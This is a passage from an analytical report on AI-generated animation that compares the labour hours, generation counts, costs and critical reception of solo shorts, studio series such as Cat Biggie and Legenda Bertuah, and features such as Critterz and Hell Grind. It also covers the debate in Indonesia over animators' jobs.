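Houbre first tried generating video from text alone, but faces melted. He then made character sheets, used them to generate a still for every shot, and animated only the stills he liked. A fight scene worked almost at once, but Houbre writes in *The Recipe* that the hardest scene was two people talking over coffee. He wanted to alternate between a view of one character's face and a view from behind the same character, and he generated hundreds of images for a few seconds of film.

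Conversations are harder to generate than fights, probably because of the usual drift between clips. The room, the cups and both people have to match in two opposite views of one table, while in a fight the background rushes past and viewers have little time to compare. This is a problem for anyone making a series, since so much television is people talking in rooms. Newer models can cut between two speakers within one clip, which should make a scene like Houbre's coffee scene easier than it was in 2025.

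Sound took Houbre a surprising amount of time. He recorded his own performances for ElevenLabs to turn into the characters' voices, and went through about twenty versions of each line. It helped that he had recorded his own guitar music for years and already knew how to use equalisers and compressors. He expects later episodes to go much faster now that the tools are set up. That is reasonable, and it is also why Blendl's four hours need careful reading, since an episode takes less time than the first one once the cast and method are settled.

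At the other extreme, Spencer reports in *How I Created a Self-Directed Animated Short* that a film of just over two minutes took him about nine months. He combined AI tools with other methods because he wanted the work to remain visibly his own at every stage. The nine months are elapsed time, and he may have worked only in the evenings. Still, his film is less than a minute longer than an episode of *Zero to Hero*. The time needed to make a minute of animation depends heavily on how much the maker wants to control.

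### The same length with a small team

HaZ Dulull's series has a more professional finish and took more work per minute. Dulull, who has worked in film, television, visual effects and games, turned his pixel-art game *Astro Burn* into ten one-minute vertical episodes for phones. According to GamesBeat's *Astroburn expands into AI-powered animated vertical micro-series*, the writer-director Abe Scheuermann spent about one working week on each episode, from script to final file. That is around 40 hours per finished minute, more than ten times what Blendl reports.

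The figure comes from publicity for Showcraft, the platform on which they made the series. Nura Studios, which makes Showcraft and employs Scheuermann, had as much reason as Higgsfield to publish a low number, so a figure as high as a week for one minute is easier to believe.

More than one person made *Astro Burn*. Dulull supplied the game's artwork, which Nura used to train the model, and sent back annotated notes on each version. Three actors recorded the voices, and the music came from human composers through a licensing library. Scheuermann preferred actors because he finds that AI voices have almost no nuance. Houbre worked alone and had to find the nuance himself in twenty attempts per line. Foley notes in *This indie dev found a use for AI* that Dulull had already made a computer-animated film, *Max Beyond*, with the game engine Unreal.

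Most of these makers already had a relevant skill. Blendl can animate, Dulull has directed, and Houbre, who started with the least, could mix sound. Their projects are also easier to make than an ordinary television episode, in ways a viewer may not notice. They last a few minutes at most. The fairy tale uses long shots and an existing, famous plot, and Dulull's cast and world came from the game.

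### Longer solo films and their faults

Some solo work is longer. Alex Howell wrote, directed and produced *AI Anime Hero Reluctantly Returns… Again*, a comedy about a schoolgirl who keeps landing in a fantasy anime. It runs for ten minutes and four seconds and cost £208, according to its entry on FilmFreeway, a site where film-makers submit work to festivals. So by April 2025, one person could already fill half a television slot cheaply.

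Hooroo Jackson has gone much further, releasing an 88-minute anime feature, *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, in July 2024 and two more animated features in 2025. His announcement on PR Newswire, *From $405 Budget to Cinematic Revolution* (2024), puts the budget of *DreadClub* at $405, and he says in *Notes on the Genesis Run* that the film took six months.

Eighty-eight minutes is the length of four 22-minute episodes. At that pace, a twelve-episode season would take a year and a half, which is within the one to two years Noureddine gives for a studio. So with the tools of 2024, a solo creator could already match a studio's production time, though not a weekly broadcast schedule. This doesn't show that anybody would accept the result as a replacement for the studio's series, a question outside critics have addressed.

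Book and Film Globe's *The Verdict on the AI-Generated Film ‘DreadClub’* calls the film borderline unwatchable. The reviewer, William Schwartz, complains that it consists of fast cuts to whoever is speaking, the characters never stop talking, and usually little moves except their lips. The drawing style changes radically from one cut to the next. The heroine mostly stays recognisable, but a robot called Jamboree is sometimes a computer and sometimes a phone. An animation director at a studio would send nearly all of those shots back to be redone.

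Film Threat's review of *DreadClub* is much kinder, scoring it 7.5 out of 10 and praising the detailed backgrounds and the voices, but the reviewer found the lip movements uneven and had trouble following the plot. The two reviews disagree about the film's quality but describe similar weaknesses. Jackson reached feature length partly by making a film in which people mostly talk, which his tools handled badly. He also counts thirteen reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, 85% of them positive at the peak, so Schwartz's verdict isn't typical of the critics who reviewed the film.

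Some of these faults come from the limits of 2024's tools. Jackson writes that keeping a character consistent used to depend on luck and now only requires asking for it. He still admits to shaky consistency and poor lip sync in *Strings*, his February 2026 feature, which imitates live action. He leaves such faults in on purpose, an approach he calls "Release the trainwreck". He argues that late fixes bring diminishing returns, and he would rather start the next film.

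A studio employs people to object to flawed shots. For someone working alone, repairing a shot takes time from the next episode, so it is often sensible to leave the shot as it is. This is a large part of why solo hours look so low. The hours Blendl, Valics and Houbre report are for films whose maker also had to notice the faults and decide whether to fix them.

### Has anyone kept up 22-minute episodes?

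No solo creator appears to have released a run of 22-minute animated episodes made with AI. The generation cost that invideo advertises for one, about $6,900, is scaled up from the cost of a three-minute episode made by two people. That scaling holds only if later minutes are as easy to make as early ones. In a longer story, characters return after dozens of shots, and He and colleagues found that consistency got sharply worse across gaps of that length.

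A creator known as Kavan the Kid made *Chronicles of Bone*, an AI-generated fantasy series, at his desk and has written five seasons. Fiumi (2026) reports in *How an AI film series gets sold!* that Freepik, which sells stock images and AI image tools, has bought the whole first season. As with *Zero to Hero*, the money comes from a company that sells AI tools to people who want to make their own series. A purchase by a broadcaster with no AI tools to sell would be better evidence that the series can replace a studio's.

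A team of four made *Arena Zero*, the science-fiction pilot for Higgsfield's own line of series, with more than 5,000 generations, according to GamesBeat's *Higgsfield launches crowdsourced AI TV pilot where influencers are AI film stars*. One person spending five minutes on each generation would need over ten working weeks just to review them. A comedy with simple designs might need fewer attempts, because the characters in *Arena Zero* are realistic and viewers forgive less in a realistic face than in a cartoon one.

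Jackson is the person best placed to make a solo animated season, but he has been moving away from animation. His journal *The Making of 'A Very Long Carriage Ride'* covers six months in which he made his second animated feature in two styles at once, which nearly killed him, according to the publisher's description. He planned *Strings* as an animated film in the style of 1950s Disney, then switched to imitation live action and finished directing and editing it in eight weeks. He decided afterwards that animation itself had been the exhausting part. Zack London, who also made AI shorts alone, took on about thirty people when he moved to a feature.

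## Cat Biggie and Legenda Bertuah, series made by small studio teams

Companies that commission or broadcast a series have to deliver every episode on time and to some standard, and those that have tried this with AI have used teams. The South Korean entertainment company CJ ENM put six people on *Cat Biggie*, and the Indonesian channel TRANS7 put about ten on *Legenda Bertuah*. By the companies' own figures, these teams spent several times as many hours on each finished minute as Blendl or Valics did working alone.

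### Cat Biggie

*Cat Biggie* follows a chubby grey cat who unexpectedly becomes the father of a baby chick. It has 30 two-minute episodes and no dialogue. CJ ENM showed it to the press on 30 June 2025 and planned to release it worldwide on YouTube from July. According to CJ ENM (2025), six specialists finished the series in five months, including planning and character development. Baek Hyun-jung, who heads the company's AI production, led the work.

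Six people working 160 hours a month for five months put in about 4,800 hours, or 80 hours per finished minute. If the figures are right, that is less than half of what Dupré's quotas imply for a conventional 3D series, which is a large saving but well short of Katzenberg's 90%. At that rate, one person would need about eleven years to make a season of twelve 22-minute episodes.

CJ ENM preferred to compare *Cat Biggie* with a typical five-minute 3D animation, which takes three to four months, and this comparison is more flattering. Kidscreen's *CJ ENM goes all in on AI* describes that as the studio's own usual pace. *Cat Biggie* was produced at 12 minutes a month, seven to ten times as fast. But the comparison leaves out how many people make the ordinary film and how many other films they are working on. Dupré's plan delivers 12 minutes every week, about four times the pace of *Cat Biggie*,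 because its crew is much larger.

Some of the saving also came from the type of series CJ ENM chose. The episodes have no dialogue, so nobody had to record voices, match lips to speech or dub them for other countries, and video models still handle speech badly. The main characters are animals, and each story lasts only two minutes, which leaves little time for their appearance to drift. Zilbalodis saved work in a similar way on *Flow*.

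Baek said the key challenge was "controlling and expressing the dynamic movements unique to animation". Her team converted the characters into 3D data and trained the company's production system, Cinematic AI, on them. This gave the system a fixed record of each character, which ordinary video models lack. Preparing the record takes work before the first episode, so it makes more sense for a 30-episode series than for a single short.

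The launch event was also an advertisement for Cinematic AI. The Korea Times' *Can AI content be truly original?* (2025) reports that CJ ENM called the project "notable in speed and scale". The company therefore had a reason to keep its count of hours low, and its total is still about 25 times Blendl's per finished minute. Its staff may have worked more slowly, but a studio with a reputation to protect probably also rejects more clips.

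### Legenda Bertuah

*Legenda Bertuah* looks more like ordinary television. TRANS7 has broadcast its half-hour episodes on free-to-air television since January 2026, and each tells a different Indonesian folktale. It is reportedly Indonesia's first series animated entirely by AI. *AI Generated the Animation for This TV Show* (Salim, 2026), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes how the staff make it.

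People write the script, draw up the storyboard and agree on the images. Prompt engineers, who write the instructions for the models, then use ChatGPT to produce a still for each scene. The stills keep the characters and settings consistent, and Google's Veo turns them into video. Producers edit the clips and correct the sound, colours and lighting. They also consult experts on the folktales to get the story, clothes and backgrounds right. Some of the prompt engineers used to be camera operators, and others worked in IT.

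This is close to the method Houbre used alone for *Voidborn*, except that specialists divide the work. The anthology format also helps, because each character only has to look the same for one half-hour episode, but the team needs a new cast every time.

The finished animation still had faults. In the episode about Timun Mas, a girl who fights an evil giant, Salim noticed that the giant's eyes look the wrong way at one point and that the frames jump around during the battle.

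TRANS7's spokesperson, Mira Khairunnisa, said that about ten people work on the show and that an episode takes a month. If all ten spend that month on one episode, it takes 1,600 hours of work, or about 53 hours per finished minute. But the channel aired 14 episodes between January and 12 April, roughly one a week, so either the team began about a year before the premiere or it worked on several episodes at once. If ten people finish an episode every week, the figure falls to about 13 hours per finished minute. Both figures would be somewhat higher if the half hour includes adverts. One person would need between ten weeks and ten months to make each episode, so a weekly series needs a team even at the lower figure.

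### The argument in Indonesia

Khairunnisa denied that TRANS7 had chosen AI mainly to save money. She said that making a programme this way is "not that cheap", that the channel regards AI as a new tool to develop, and that it was creating jobs rather than eliminating them. Satriaddin Maharinga, a director and actor also known as Arie Kriting, thought the motive was money. He pointed out that Indonesia has professional animators who have spent years learning their craft. One viewer asked on social media whether the country really lacked animators or whether the channel was too broke to hire them.

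Khairunnisa and Maharinga could both be partly right. At invideo's price of about $315 a finished minute, the clips for half an hour would cost roughly $9,500. That may be much more than a studio talk show costs, but it is far less than drawn or 3D animation would cost, even at Indonesian wages.

Whether the series took work from animators depends on what TRANS7 would have done otherwise. If it would have ordered the folktales from an animation studio, the ten jobs replaced a larger number of jobs there. If it would have filled the slot with something else, the series didn't directly take work from animators, although other broadcasters may now decide they don't need a studio either.

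The jobs Khairunnisa described don't include an animator's. Dermawan Syamsuddin of the Indonesian Animation Industry Association said that the characters' movements and acting were exaggerated, and that the result should not count as animation because it lacks a cartoon look. The objection to the look is weak, since plenty of animation aims at realism, but the criticism of the acting is stronger. Some viewers made a related complaint that the expressions and voices were stiff. Characters can be both overacted and stiff if nobody has planned the performance, and a person who animates a still with a short prompt leaves most of the gestures to the model.

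Franklin Darmadi, a film director who uses AI to remove unwanted objects from shots, had a similar reservation. He said current tools miss tiny involuntary facial expressions and lack human spontaneity. Other viewers liked the show. One called it "really cool" and thought it would help younger Indonesians learn their legends.

The association's research deputy, Irvan Satya Prana, was more worried about employment. He said that his students and former students find it much harder to get work, that many people have been laid off, and that artists urgently need specific policies to protect them. Indonesia has no figures on how many jobs AI has created or removed in the field. The Ministry of Creative Economy replied that it was speeding up a move from moral guidelines to legally binding rules, which would limit mass lay-offs and secure fair pay for creators. It also said that humans should continue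 to make key creative decisions.

According to Khairunnisa, TRANS7 already meets that last condition, since people write, storyboard and edit each episode. A rule that protected only creative decisions would therefore do little for animators, because Veo now does their part of the work.

The government faced the same complaint when its communications ministry used generative AI in an advertisement for a free meals programme. Ratnasari and Sumartias's *Ethical considerations of using generative Artificial Intelligence in advertising* examines the YouTube comments, in which critics thought the advertisement disrespectful to local animators. Hundreds of local animators have worked on the animated film *Garuda di Dadaku*, and RRI's *Garuda di Dadaku Showcases the Strength of Indonesia’s Animation Industry* stresses that artists created all its images without AI.

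### Twins Hinahima and its 95%

The producers of the Japanese short *Twins Hinahima* kept their animators and used AI models for a narrower range of tasks. The 24-minute episode, first aired on 28 March 2025, follows two schoolgirls who want to go viral on TikTok and stray into a strange world. Frontier Works, an established anime producer, made it with KaKa Creation, a newer company that specialises in AI.

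Frontier Works and KaKa Creation announced that more than 95% of the shots in *Twins Hinahima* would use AI. They called their approach "supportive AI", meaning a tool for creators, and argued that such tools could help an industry with too few workers and excessive hours, according to Hodgkins in *Frontier Works, KaKa Creation's Twins Hinahima AI Anime Reveals March 29 TV*.

Matt Ferg, a director of animated television, thinks the 95% figure is more than a bit misleading. In Life in the Machine's *AI Anime Case Study*, he finds that people wrote, storyboarded, designed, voiced and animated the film in conventional ways and used AI at only two stages.

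The first was the backgrounds. The team used Stable Diffusion, an image model, to turn photographs of real places into anime-style paintings. Artists often had to touch these up, and the producer Naomichi Iizuka said the model had particular trouble with clouds.

The second was the look of the characters. Animators built them as 3D puppets and moved them by hand or with motion capture, which records an actor's movements. Stable Diffusion then repainted the frames to look hand-drawn. The team had fine-tuned the model on the veteran designer Takumi Yokota's drawings of the characters.

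*Twins Hinahima* used a model in nearly every shot, but not to animate any of them. Under the usual distinction, a work is AI-generated if its final images come from a model and AI-assisted if people make or rework them with a model's help. The series falls between the two because a model painted most of the final images over movement that people had made, and people then corrected the results.

Hodgkins lists fourteen names before the voice cast, including a main animator, a 3D animation director and a modeller. Only three of the fourteen have AI in their job titles. The producers have not said how many hours the team worked, so the short can't be compared with *Cat Biggie* on labour.

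Many studios already use cel-shading, which renders 3D characters with flat colours and outlines so that they look drawn. The producers claimed that their method was cheaper and that the model could hide places where parts of a puppet pass through each other, which an animator would otherwise have to fix by correcting the underlying movement.

In Life in the Machine, Ferg writes that hair and in-between frames jitter, especially when the camera moves, and that quality control would have flagged this at once on any show he has directed. The jitter also seems hard to repair because it is in the finished frames. He found the art direction inconsistent, especially in the surreal scenes, and the film generic overall.

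The jitter probably has the same cause as the flicker in Corridor's short, and a 2026 video model should remove much of it. Such a model would not fix Ferg's more serious complaint, that the art direction lacked coherence, because that needed a person to decide what the other world should look like.

When the companies announced *Twins Hinahima* in December 2024, several people online expressed disappointment, as *Anime made with 95% AI sparks mixed reactions* reports. After the broadcast, the response was mixed and in some cases warmer than expected, according to Anime Senpai's *World's First 95% AI-Created Anime 'Twins Hinahima' Releases to Positive Reception*. The layered story, which people had written without AI, surprised some viewers.

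In the fan discussion *Twins Hinahima, episode 1*, one viewer thought it "oddly cohesive looking, though pretty wobbly" and was impressed by what the team had done with three-year-old tools. Another asked whether this was "the AI shit one". A third said that AniList, a catalogue where fans track what they watch, had left the short out, mainly because of the backlash. These few comments suggest that some fans had formed an opinion of the method before they judged the film.

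### Renewals and imitators

None of the three appears to have had a second series by December 2026. *Twins Hinahima* remains a single episode. When CJ ENM launched *Cat Biggie*, it said its next AI projects would be a film and a drama.

The Malaysian channel TV3 announced *Misteri di Sebalik Order* in 2025 as the country's first animated series made entirely with generative AI, according to Adam Lobo TV's *TV3 to Launch ‘Misteri di Sebalik Order,’ First Fully AI-Generated Animated Series*. Liputan6's *Rano Karno Blak-blakan Bahaya AI di Balik Produksi Serial Rimba Raya* (2026) covers *Rimba Raya*, an Indonesian series that uses AI, and a warning about the technology from Rano Karno, the deputy governor of Jakarta.

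*New Keluarga Somat* is the most informative of these projects because its owner has published how much it saved. The Indonesian media group Emtek revived this 2013 family comedy in February 2026 and aired it daily. Artists used AI to extend drawings beyond their original frame and to change clothes, props or lighting without redrawing them. They kept the results consistent with the series' existing design guides. Google Cloud (2026), which supplies the models, reports a 30% reduction in time and cost.

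The 30% saving is much smaller than the one CJ ENM's figures imply, but Emtek's artists still worked on the images themselves and had to match an established look. The series was the most popular local animated programme of Ramadan 2026, and the channel's audience share was 74% higher in prime time and 90% higher in the slot before dawn than the year before. This is better evidence of demand than any available for the other series, although viewers' existing loyalty to the Somat family may have mattered more than the AI.

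Amazon's Prime Video has ordered three animated projects made on its own AI platform, according to Creative Bloq's *KPop Demon Hunters fans are fuming over Amazon's AI animation mockbuster*. One of them, *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, struck fans as an imitation of Netflix's hit film. The animator Jorge R. Gutierrez, whom Amazon had named as a participant, then announced he was dropping out.

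## Critterz and Hell Grind, feature films made by about fifteen people

A feature film is a harder test of AI tools than *Cat Biggie* or *Legenda Bertuah* because it has to sustain one story with the same cast for about an hour and a half. In May 2026 the producers of two such films were in Cannes, and both said their team had fifteen people. *Critterz*, a family animation built on OpenAI's models, has a budget of up to $30 million and is unfinished. Higgsfield says its completed action fantasy, *Hell Grind*, took two weeks and cost less than $500,000.

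### The plan for Critterz

*Critterz* began in 2022, when Chad Nelson, who now works at OpenAI, used the company's image model DALL-E to design a forest full of small creatures. Nelson and Nik Kleverov, of the Los Angeles agency Native Foreign, turned the designs into a five-minute short, released in April 2023. OpenAI paid for it, according to eWeek's *Hollywood’s Latest AI Experiment*. In Masters of Scale's *OpenAI’s Critterz blowback*, a June 2026 podcast interview, Kleverov describes the short as a nature documentary that turns into a comedy sketch once the animals start arguing with the narrator.

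The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* credits the short partly to an early version of Sora, OpenAI's video model. But Kleverov says that people animated it with the standard industry tools Unreal Engine and After Effects, and that he began testing Sora later. The short therefore showed that a model could design characters, which a few people do in a studio, but not that it could animate them, which takes far more people.

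ETCentric's *OpenAI Making Its Film Debut with $30M Animation 'Critterz'* (2025) reports that Federation Studios in Paris was funding *Critterz*, and that its British subsidiary, Vertigo Films, would produce it with Native Foreign. OpenAI supplied the models. Animated features usually take about three years, but the producers wanted to finish this one in nine months and premiere it at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026.

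The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver* reports that writers who had worked on *Paddington in Peru* contributed to the script, artists made the initial drawings, and actors recorded the voices. OpenAI's language model GPT-5, along with image and video generators such as Sora, would do much of the rest. The producers had a legal reason to employ artists and actors, because fully AI-generated work cannot be copyrighted.

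Kleverov says the team has since hired character and world designers, who now draw every character and place by hand before a model animates anything. The designs also make it easier to get usable clips, which is the main practical problem. When the team starts from a strong key frame, Kleverov needs about five to ten generations per shot. For some shots in a 2024 Toys "R" Us commercial, which he made from text prompts alone, he needed about a thousand.

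### Fifteen people or thirty

Landymore's *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles* quotes James Richardson of Vertigo Films as saying that a film like this would once have taken 300 people three years, or 200 people four years, and "we’re doing it in nine months with 15 people". By his figures, 800 to 900 person-years of work fell to about 11, a cut of almost 99%, which is larger than the cut implied by Katzenberg's forecast of a tenth of the artists.

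The headcount is uncertain. The Decoder put the team at about 30 in 2025. Richardson may have been counting only a core crew, or the team may have shrunk. Thirty people working for nine months would double the labour to about 22 person-years, still a tiny fraction of the conventional figure.

The budget suggests that neither number includes everyone. If each of 15 people earned $300,000, their pay would total $4.5 million. The rest of a budget close to $30 million would have to go on generation, music, writers, voice actors and other outside costs, some of which are labour. The budget is also large by European standards, several times that of *Flow*, so *Critterz* is cheap only compared with a Hollywood film.

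Richardson was also describing a plan. When he spoke in May 2026, the film was unfinished and had just lost the model that generated its shots.

### What the closure of Sora did

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down Sora. According to The Next Web, the app had peaked at about a million users, lost more than half of them, and was costing about $1 million a day in computing. The app and website stopped working on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, to close on 24 September. Disney, which had signed a deal with OpenAI less than three months before the announcement, reportedly had under an hour's notice. Kleverov, one of Sora's first seven outside testers, found out at about the same time as everyone else.

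The closure only partly explains why the film missed its festival premiere, although Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) attributes the missed premiere to it. OpenAI kept the API open for the production, and Kleverov says the team could have finished the film with Sora but chose not to rely on a model that would soon lose support. A place at the festival was never certain either, since the organisers hadn't promised one and some French groups had called for a boycott.

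A nine-month production already under way in September 2025 should have had most of its shots by March. If *Critterz* had been that far along, the producers would have been tempted to generate the remaining shots before the API closed. Instead, Kleverov now talks about a new production lasting another six to nine months. The team may have been behind schedule, or newer models may have made its Sora shots look dated.

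When a supplier stops selling software, animation studios can usually keep running the old version on their own computers until a project ends. But OpenAI ran Sora on its own servers, so the production could not keep a copy. A replacement model draws fur, light and movement differently, so new shots may not match old ones even when the prompt is the same. Between March and May, the *Critterz* team ran what it called camera tests, treating each model as a different lens.

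The supplier also mattered more on this film than on most of Kleverov's jobs. His commercial projects take two or three months, so he picks a set of tools at the start and ignores updates until he has delivered. A feature takes longer, and a series takes longer still and has to look the same in its second season as in its first. Native Foreign had also agreed to work exclusively with OpenAI, for this film only.

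The hand-drawn designs are the production's best protection against losing a model, because artists made them without Sora and any model can use them as references. A downloadable model such as MiniMax H3 would also help, since nobody can withdraw a copy already on a studio's machines. Kleverov doesn't want to build his own tools. Other AI companies called him the day Sora closed, which made the loss easier to bear, but someone making a series alone at home is unlikely to get such calls.

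At the Cannes market, the trade fair held alongside the festival, the sales company AGC International showed buyers extracts that mixed Sora shots with newer tests. Nelson and Richardson told Bloomberg they planned to release the film in the first three months of 2027. A month later, Kleverov said production would not restart until they had settled on a partner. On his shortest schedule, production would have to restart by the end of September 2026 for the film to be ready by the end of March 2027.

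### How Higgsfield made Hell Grind

*Hell Grind* follows four street thieves whose failed heist opens a portal to the underworld. It imitates live action, but AI models generated everything on screen. Aitore Zholdaskali directed it and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov, whose earlier films have been in the Cannes festival's official programme. *Hell Grind* was screened in Cannes at private industry events, although Higgsfield's publicity encouraged people to think it was in the official programme too. Fortress of Solitude quotes a festival spokesperson denying that it was.

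The most detailed production figures come from Higgsfield, as reported by Screen Daily. Fifteen directors, cinematographers and editors made the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, most of them working together in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The two-week production time covers only what the chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, calls the execution phase. The film-makers had already spent several years developing the idea and script. Some of the crew had also practised on Higgsfield's earlier productions, according to JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film*, so they did not have to learn the tools during those two weeks.

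Each generation produced about 15 seconds of video. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that the prompts often ran to 3,000 words, specifying the camera, lens and lighting and including instructions such as "no floating props". Several of the people credited as directors spent their time writing and adjusting these prompts. One of them, Mikhail Kumarov, made the forecast in the article's title.

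The first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 finished shots, or 64 for each shot. By comparison, invideo's pair used one clip in four, and Kleverov needs five to ten attempts. The generations amount to about 67 hours of footage, more than 99% of it unused. Mashrabov told Screen Daily there was "definitely a feeling of a slot machine", and that scenes with several characters could take hundreds of attempts before everyone stood in the right place.

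If the rest of the film needed as many attempts per minute, the total was about 61,000 generations. Fifteen people working only on clips, twelve hours a day for fourteen days, would have had about two and a half minutes for each one, including the time to write and revise prompts. That is possible if most failures are obvious at a glance and the crew reused long passages of prompts. But it leaves no time for editing, sound or discussion, so either the later parts needed fewer attempts or the two weeks do not include all the work.

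By the same arithmetic, the crew worked about 2,500 hours at most during those two weeks, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person. A determined film-maker could find the time. The bigger obstacle is the $400,000 that Higgsfield reports for computing. That is about $4,200 per finished minute, against the $315 that invideo quotes. Creative Bloq says the film started out as a series, and its 95 minutes would fill slightly more than four 22-minute episodes. One person making a season at this selection rate would need more than a million dollars for generation.

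Higgsfield depends on outside suppliers too. The crew used ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, according to Notebookcheck. Higgsfield also offers other companies' models, which once included Sora. If ByteDance withdrew its model, the crew could switch to another more easily than a production tied to a single company, though the new shots might not match the earlier ones.

### What reviewers thought of Hell Grind

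Reviewers who saw the whole film agreed that each character looks much the same throughout, a real advance on *DreadClub*, which came out two years earlier. Barlow (2026) recalls in a TechRadar review, *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, that the films at an AI festival in Venice the year before typically lasted about five minutes.

They were less impressed by almost everything else. In JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026), the site's editor complains of a constantly jittering frame rate, a character who picks up a British accent and then loses it, and unintentionally funny dialogue. He suspects that the writers, who are from Kazakhstan, relied on AI for the English, and thinks the film might have worked better in their own language. He calls it "tedious" and thinks it falls short of even the weakest films made by people. JoBlo had published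 the trailer as an exclusive, so it had no obvious grudge against the project.

Barlow, who attended a London screening as Higgsfield's guest, was kinder. He enjoyed the fights and thought the story mostly held together, but the moments that should have felt human seemed synthetic to him. One character says "Cool!" when he is about to die. Barlow was also distracted by faces that looked like blends of famous actors. He concluded that the film was a proof of concept and that Hollywood did not need to panic yet.

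JoBlo's editor saw little choreography or weight in the action, while Barlow thought it was often the best part. Fortress of Solitude, which reviewed only the trailer and disliked it, argues that AI film-makers choose demons and explosions because spectacle hides weak performances. That fits Houbre's experience on *Voidborn*, where the fight was far easier to make than the conversation, so *Hell Grind* is an easier test of these tools than a television series would be.

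There has been little chance to find out whether ordinary cinema audiences would pay to see *Hell Grind*. Alperina reported in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that by the end of June it had been shown once in Moscow, where distributors were interested but had not committed. Higgsfield has also put the first part online.

### The comparison with a $50 million film

Mashrabov says that a comparable film made conventionally would cost about $50 million, a hundred times as much as *Hell Grind*. He has not published a budget for the conventional film. It would presumably need actors, stunts, sets and a large visual-effects crew, and its backers would expect a cinema release. Judging by the reviews, *Hell Grind* would not be an acceptable substitute. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that Higgsfield was not trying to compete with anyone.

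The saving is smaller compared with ordinary television animation, which costs an average of about €880,000 an hour in France, or roughly €14,700 a minute. If Higgsfield's total is right, *Hell Grind* cost about $5,300 a minute, around a third as much. That is still a big reduction, but the French figure covers work that broadcasters have accepted, and it includes writing and development, which Higgsfield's total may leave out.

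The total is hard to check because Higgsfield both produced the film and sells the most expensive item in its budget. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* treats the budget as what the generations "cost (or would cost)" on the platform. At $400,000 for some 61,000 generations, each one cost about $6.50, while the invideo pair paid at most $5.80 a clip. Higgsfield's figure is therefore close to what an outside customer might pay, but the company may have spent less on its own film.

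Other costs may be missing. After computing, less than $100,000 remains, which is enough to pay fifteen people for two weeks but not for years of work on a script. It also wouldn't cover the salaries of the engineers who built the platform and could presumably help when something broke. An independent film-maker would have to buy the software, learn it and pay for failed experiments. Bleasdale's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* reports that nobody was credited for the film on IMDbPro, the industry's database, which makes it difficult to ask the crew about these costs.

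Higgsfield has an obvious motive for publishing an impressive number. Bleasdale puts the company's value at $1.4 billion and argues that the film only needs to be cheap and good enough. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (2026) reports that Higgsfield does not call itself a film studio and treats its features as teaching tools. In August 2026 the company opened a free academy that shows people the prompts behind the films and encourages them to use its platform. Higgsfield could count overspending on a film as marketing, while a studio would lose money on it.

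The same motive makes the figure of 64 attempts per shot more believable, because Higgsfield had no reason to exaggerate how often its tools fail. However, it earned its money from people who generate many clips, and it could be wasteful when generating its own.

### Arena Zero and Kök Börü

Higgsfield's pilot *Arena Zero* gives some idea of how the work changes with length. It runs for about ten minutes, was made by a team of four, and had the same director as *Hell Grind*. Its 5,000 or more generations work out to about 500 per finished minute, compared with nearly 650 for the opening of *Hell Grind*. The two crews therefore threw away clips at a similar rate, and the longer film needed more people mainly because it had more shots to get right and a deadline four people could not have met.

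GamesBeat reports that *Arena Zero* had no voice actors or motion capture. Higgsfield released it with teasers for other series, asked viewers to vote on which should continue, and offered to fund the winners. This tests an audience cheaply, but it leaves the creator dependent on a company whose main business is selling the tools.

*Kök Börü*, a 15-minute historical drama, is closer to conventional animation. *Higgsfield Debuts ‘Kök Börü’ Showcasing Hybrid Human-AI Animation Pipeline* (Sarto, 2026), an article based on Higgsfield's publicity, lists twelve people, not counting the Kazakh voice actors: five animators, two screenwriters, three sound producers, a colour artist and a sound supervisor. Higgsfield says the film took two weeks, and that a traditional production would have needed one to two years and $1 million to $2 million.

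That estimate is also somewhat high. At the French television rate, 15 minutes would cost about €220,000, though a short this ambitious could reasonably cost more than a television episode.

The team filmed people acting out scenes and used software to transfer their timing and movement to the animated characters, a form of video-to-video generation. The team then used models for much of the in-betweening, staging and lighting.

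It is less clear who designed the characters, because Higgsfield gives two versions. In one, a model generated the character sheets and settings, and artists then improved them on drawing tablets. In the other, hand-drawn designs came first and guided the model. The difference matters for counting jobs, because artists invented the film's look in the second version but corrected the model's in the first.

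*Kök Börü* took about five times as much labour per minute of film as *Hell Grind*, since twelve people spent two weeks on 15 minutes and fifteen people spent two weeks on 95. Some of the extra labour must have gone into the drawing and acting that *Hell Grind* did without. Some may be because a film needs a world, a cast and a soundtrack however short it is.

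## Gods Don't Give Gifts, a solo creator's feature that took about 31 people

About 31 people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction feature in which AI models generated every image, as they did in *Hell Grind*. Zack London says the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, while Higgsfield says its crew made *Hell Grind* in two weeks. London had made his name with AI shorts that he produced alone, so he already had the skills, tools and audience when he decided that a feature needed a team. The film opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026.

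### From Gossip Goblin to a feature

London publishes his shorts as Gossip Goblin on YouTube and on Instagram, where he has more than 1.5 million followers. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) describes outrageous characters in a dystopia where people have altered their bodies with technology, and notes that the shorts often satirize the present. Edward Saatchi, the feature's producer, says the videos have had over a billion views.

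Short online videos suit someone working alone. Each one can have new characters, so it matters less if a model can't reproduce those from an earlier video. People watching on a phone will also probably forgive rough editing or a thin soundtrack.

The feature keeps some of these advantages because it is an anthology of four connected stories set in the world of the shorts. If the film runs for about 90 minutes, each story is roughly as long as a television episode, and, as in *Legenda Bertuah*, most characters only have to look the same for that long. This makes London's film a better guide to making a series than *Hell Grind*, which follows the same four thieves throughout.

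London had eight collaborators in May 2026, and the finished film's credits list about 31 people. He likes to point out that the team used AI to make a film fairly critical of AI. One character in the frame story rails against a world run by AI.

### What the 31 people did

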